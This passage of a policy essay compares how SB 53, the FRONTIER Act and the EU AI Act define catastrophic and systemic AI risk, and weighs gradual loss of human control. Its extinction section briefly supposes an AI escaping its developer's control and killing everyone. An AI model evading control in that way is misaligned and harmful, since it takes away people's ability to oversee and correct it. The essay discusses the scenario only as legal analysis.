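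This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is. The weakest step is the assumption that damage accumulates faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a major problem. Greenhouse gases accumulate because they stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but unemployment can fall again and governments can regain trust. The hypothesis allows for partial recoveries, but it needs a reason why they would not be enough.

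There is some evidence for the first steps of a slow loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "passive loss of control" for an outcome in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. It cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours on their own after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both results show that people can become dependent on AI quickly, but neither shows that an institution could not reverse that dependence.

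An accumulative collapse would be existential by Bostrom's definition, which depends on the outcome and not on the speed. SB 53 would be much harder to apply to such a collapse. If the final shock were a drought, the only event that looked like a disaster would not have involved AI. Kasirzadeh hopes the hypothesis can reconcile people who fear extinction with people who care about present harms such as surveillance and misinformation, because those harms may be early stages of the catastrophe.

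### The case for a narrow trigger

There is a strong argument for narrow wording in the emergency powers of the FRONTIER Act. If the government can take a product off the market, the company needs to know in advance what would justify that, and a judge needs to be able to check whether the justification holds. A court can find out whether 51 people died in an attack, but it would struggle to decide when a ministry became too dependent on software, or which of a dozen companies was responsible.

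The argument is weaker for SB 53, which mainly requires companies to describe risks and the precautions they take. A company could describe how its chatbot might harm people over several years without anyone having to prove the danger in court. The drawback would be longer, and perhaps vaguer, reports.

Supporters of narrow definitions can also point out that other laws deal with other harms. Families can sue over a death linked to a chatbot, and financial supervisors already watch for crashes. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect consumers and minors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. OpenAI took a similar approach when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported that the company said it would instead rely on monitoring how people use its models and on its terms of service, which restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying.

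These alternatives have gaps. Bengio and Clare's report warns that existing liability law may not suit AI, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. Terms of service are weaker than a law because the company that writes them can change them. The slow loss of control is the hardest case for this defence, because each decision to hand over a task may be legal and even sensible, so no regulator has an obvious reason to intervene.

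### Two opposite meanings of "systemic"

Some writers on AI use "systemic" for gradual harm to institutions. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is nearly the opposite of the definition in the AI Act, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors warn readers about the difference in their report's glossary.

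The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Its chapter on systemic risks therefore covers none of the four risks that the EU's code always treats as systemic. An official who asked for the latest evidence on systemic risk could receive a study of job losses if the researcher used the report's definition, or a study of chemical weapons if the researcher used the code's.

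The report's own list of systemic risks has also changed. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, included market concentration, environmental damage, threats to privacy and effects on labour markets, and also discussed copyright. The 2026 chapter covers only labour markets and human autonomy, because that edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2026 edition still discusses the danger of many industries relying on a few models, but as a challenge for institutions. It reports that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect. National studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect on overall employment, though other research found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

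Uuk and colleagues adopted the EU's definition but read it much more broadly than the code's drafters later did. They began with 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted the risks in them into 13 categories:

- control, security, warfare and governance;
- democracy, fundamental rights, discrimination and information;
- the economy, the environment and concentrated power;
- irreversible social change and harm to non-humans.

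The code's mandatory risks correspond roughly to four of the taxonomy's categories: control, security, warfare and information. The taxonomy lists risks that academics have written about and, by design, does not assess how plausible they are. It is broad partly because the search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk".

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts that grouped the AI Act's examples into four categories: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as chemical weapons, and harmful bias. Loss of control was not a separate category. The final code has four mandatory risks, which include loss of control but not bias.

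The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers gradual harm poorly, partly because it ties the risk to advanced capabilities. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude that the EU's older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. It lists concerns such as public health and elections, whether or not an advanced capability caused the harm. They argue that large-scale discrimination and false information from chatbots may not qualify under the AI Act, because less advanced models cause them too.

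Hacker and his co-authors also object that the AI Act looks for danger inside individual models, although research on financial crises has long concentrated on how institutions affect one another. They distinguish four levels at which AI could cause systemic harm:

1. One widely used model fails.
2. Several models fail in the same way at the same time.
3. A model and a large online platform reinforce each other's effects.
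4. Public or financial institutions build AI into their work and become dependent on it.

A crash caused by several similar trading models would be at the second level, and the slow loss of control would be at the fourth. At both levels, every company could truthfully report that its own model had passed its tests.

One remedy Hacker and colleagues propose is to drop the definition's condition that a risk must significantly affect the EU market, since democracy and fundamental rights are not just economic matters. This would make the law's purpose clearer but cover few additional harms, because almost any harm on that scale affects trade. Loosening the definition's link to the most advanced capabilities would cover more. It would also weaken the reason for placing these duties only on developers of the most advanced models, since a weaker model could cause the same harm.

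Under the Digital Services Act, a platform's number of users is a reasonable measure of how many people it could harm through everyday use. This advantage is hard to copy with training compute, which is a better guide to whether a model can help design a weapon than to how many lonely people talk to it. This comparison and the taxonomy both agree with the accumulative hypothesis, but Kasirzadeh is an author of both, so they are not independent support for it.

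### Does a threshold of 50 include extinction?

Human extinction would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, but it must also meet the rest of the definition. If an AI escaped its developer's control and killed everyone, SB 53 would cover the risk, because evading control is one of the listed causes. The law probably would not apply if humanity died out after handing its institutions to obedient machines. Nor would it cover a permanent dictatorship that took power without killing anyone, though Bostrom and Ord would call that existential.

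SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" and leaves unclear whether a very unlikely disaster can be material because of its size. Suppose one model has a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The expected loss is 0.6 lives for the first model and 8,000 for the second. A company that judged materiality by probability alone could report the first risk and omit the second.

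Once a risk qualifies, California's duties are the same however many people it threatens. The company must publish the same kinds of documents, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whether the danger is to 51 people or about 8 billion. In AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature says in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but that statement does not create a duty. The FRONTIER Act differs in one respect, because its assessors would have to weigh the size of a possible catastrophe against a model's benefits.

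A low threshold for "catastrophic" can therefore obscure the risk of extinction even when the definition includes it. A company may truthfully report that its new model's "catastrophic risk" is low, and readers will not know whether the company considered anything worse than a gas attack. OpenAI set a high threshold in its policy to avoid this problem.

But with a high threshold, the law would no longer cover the outbreak with 60 deaths, and the same tests and safeguards often deal with both small and large attacks. The legislature could instead keep the figure of 50 and require companies to identify which of their risks could kill more than, say, 10 million people, the number that Bostrom and Ćirković thought was clearly large enough for a global catastrophe. These would be rough estimates, but companies already have to estimate roughly whether a risk could harm more than 50 people.
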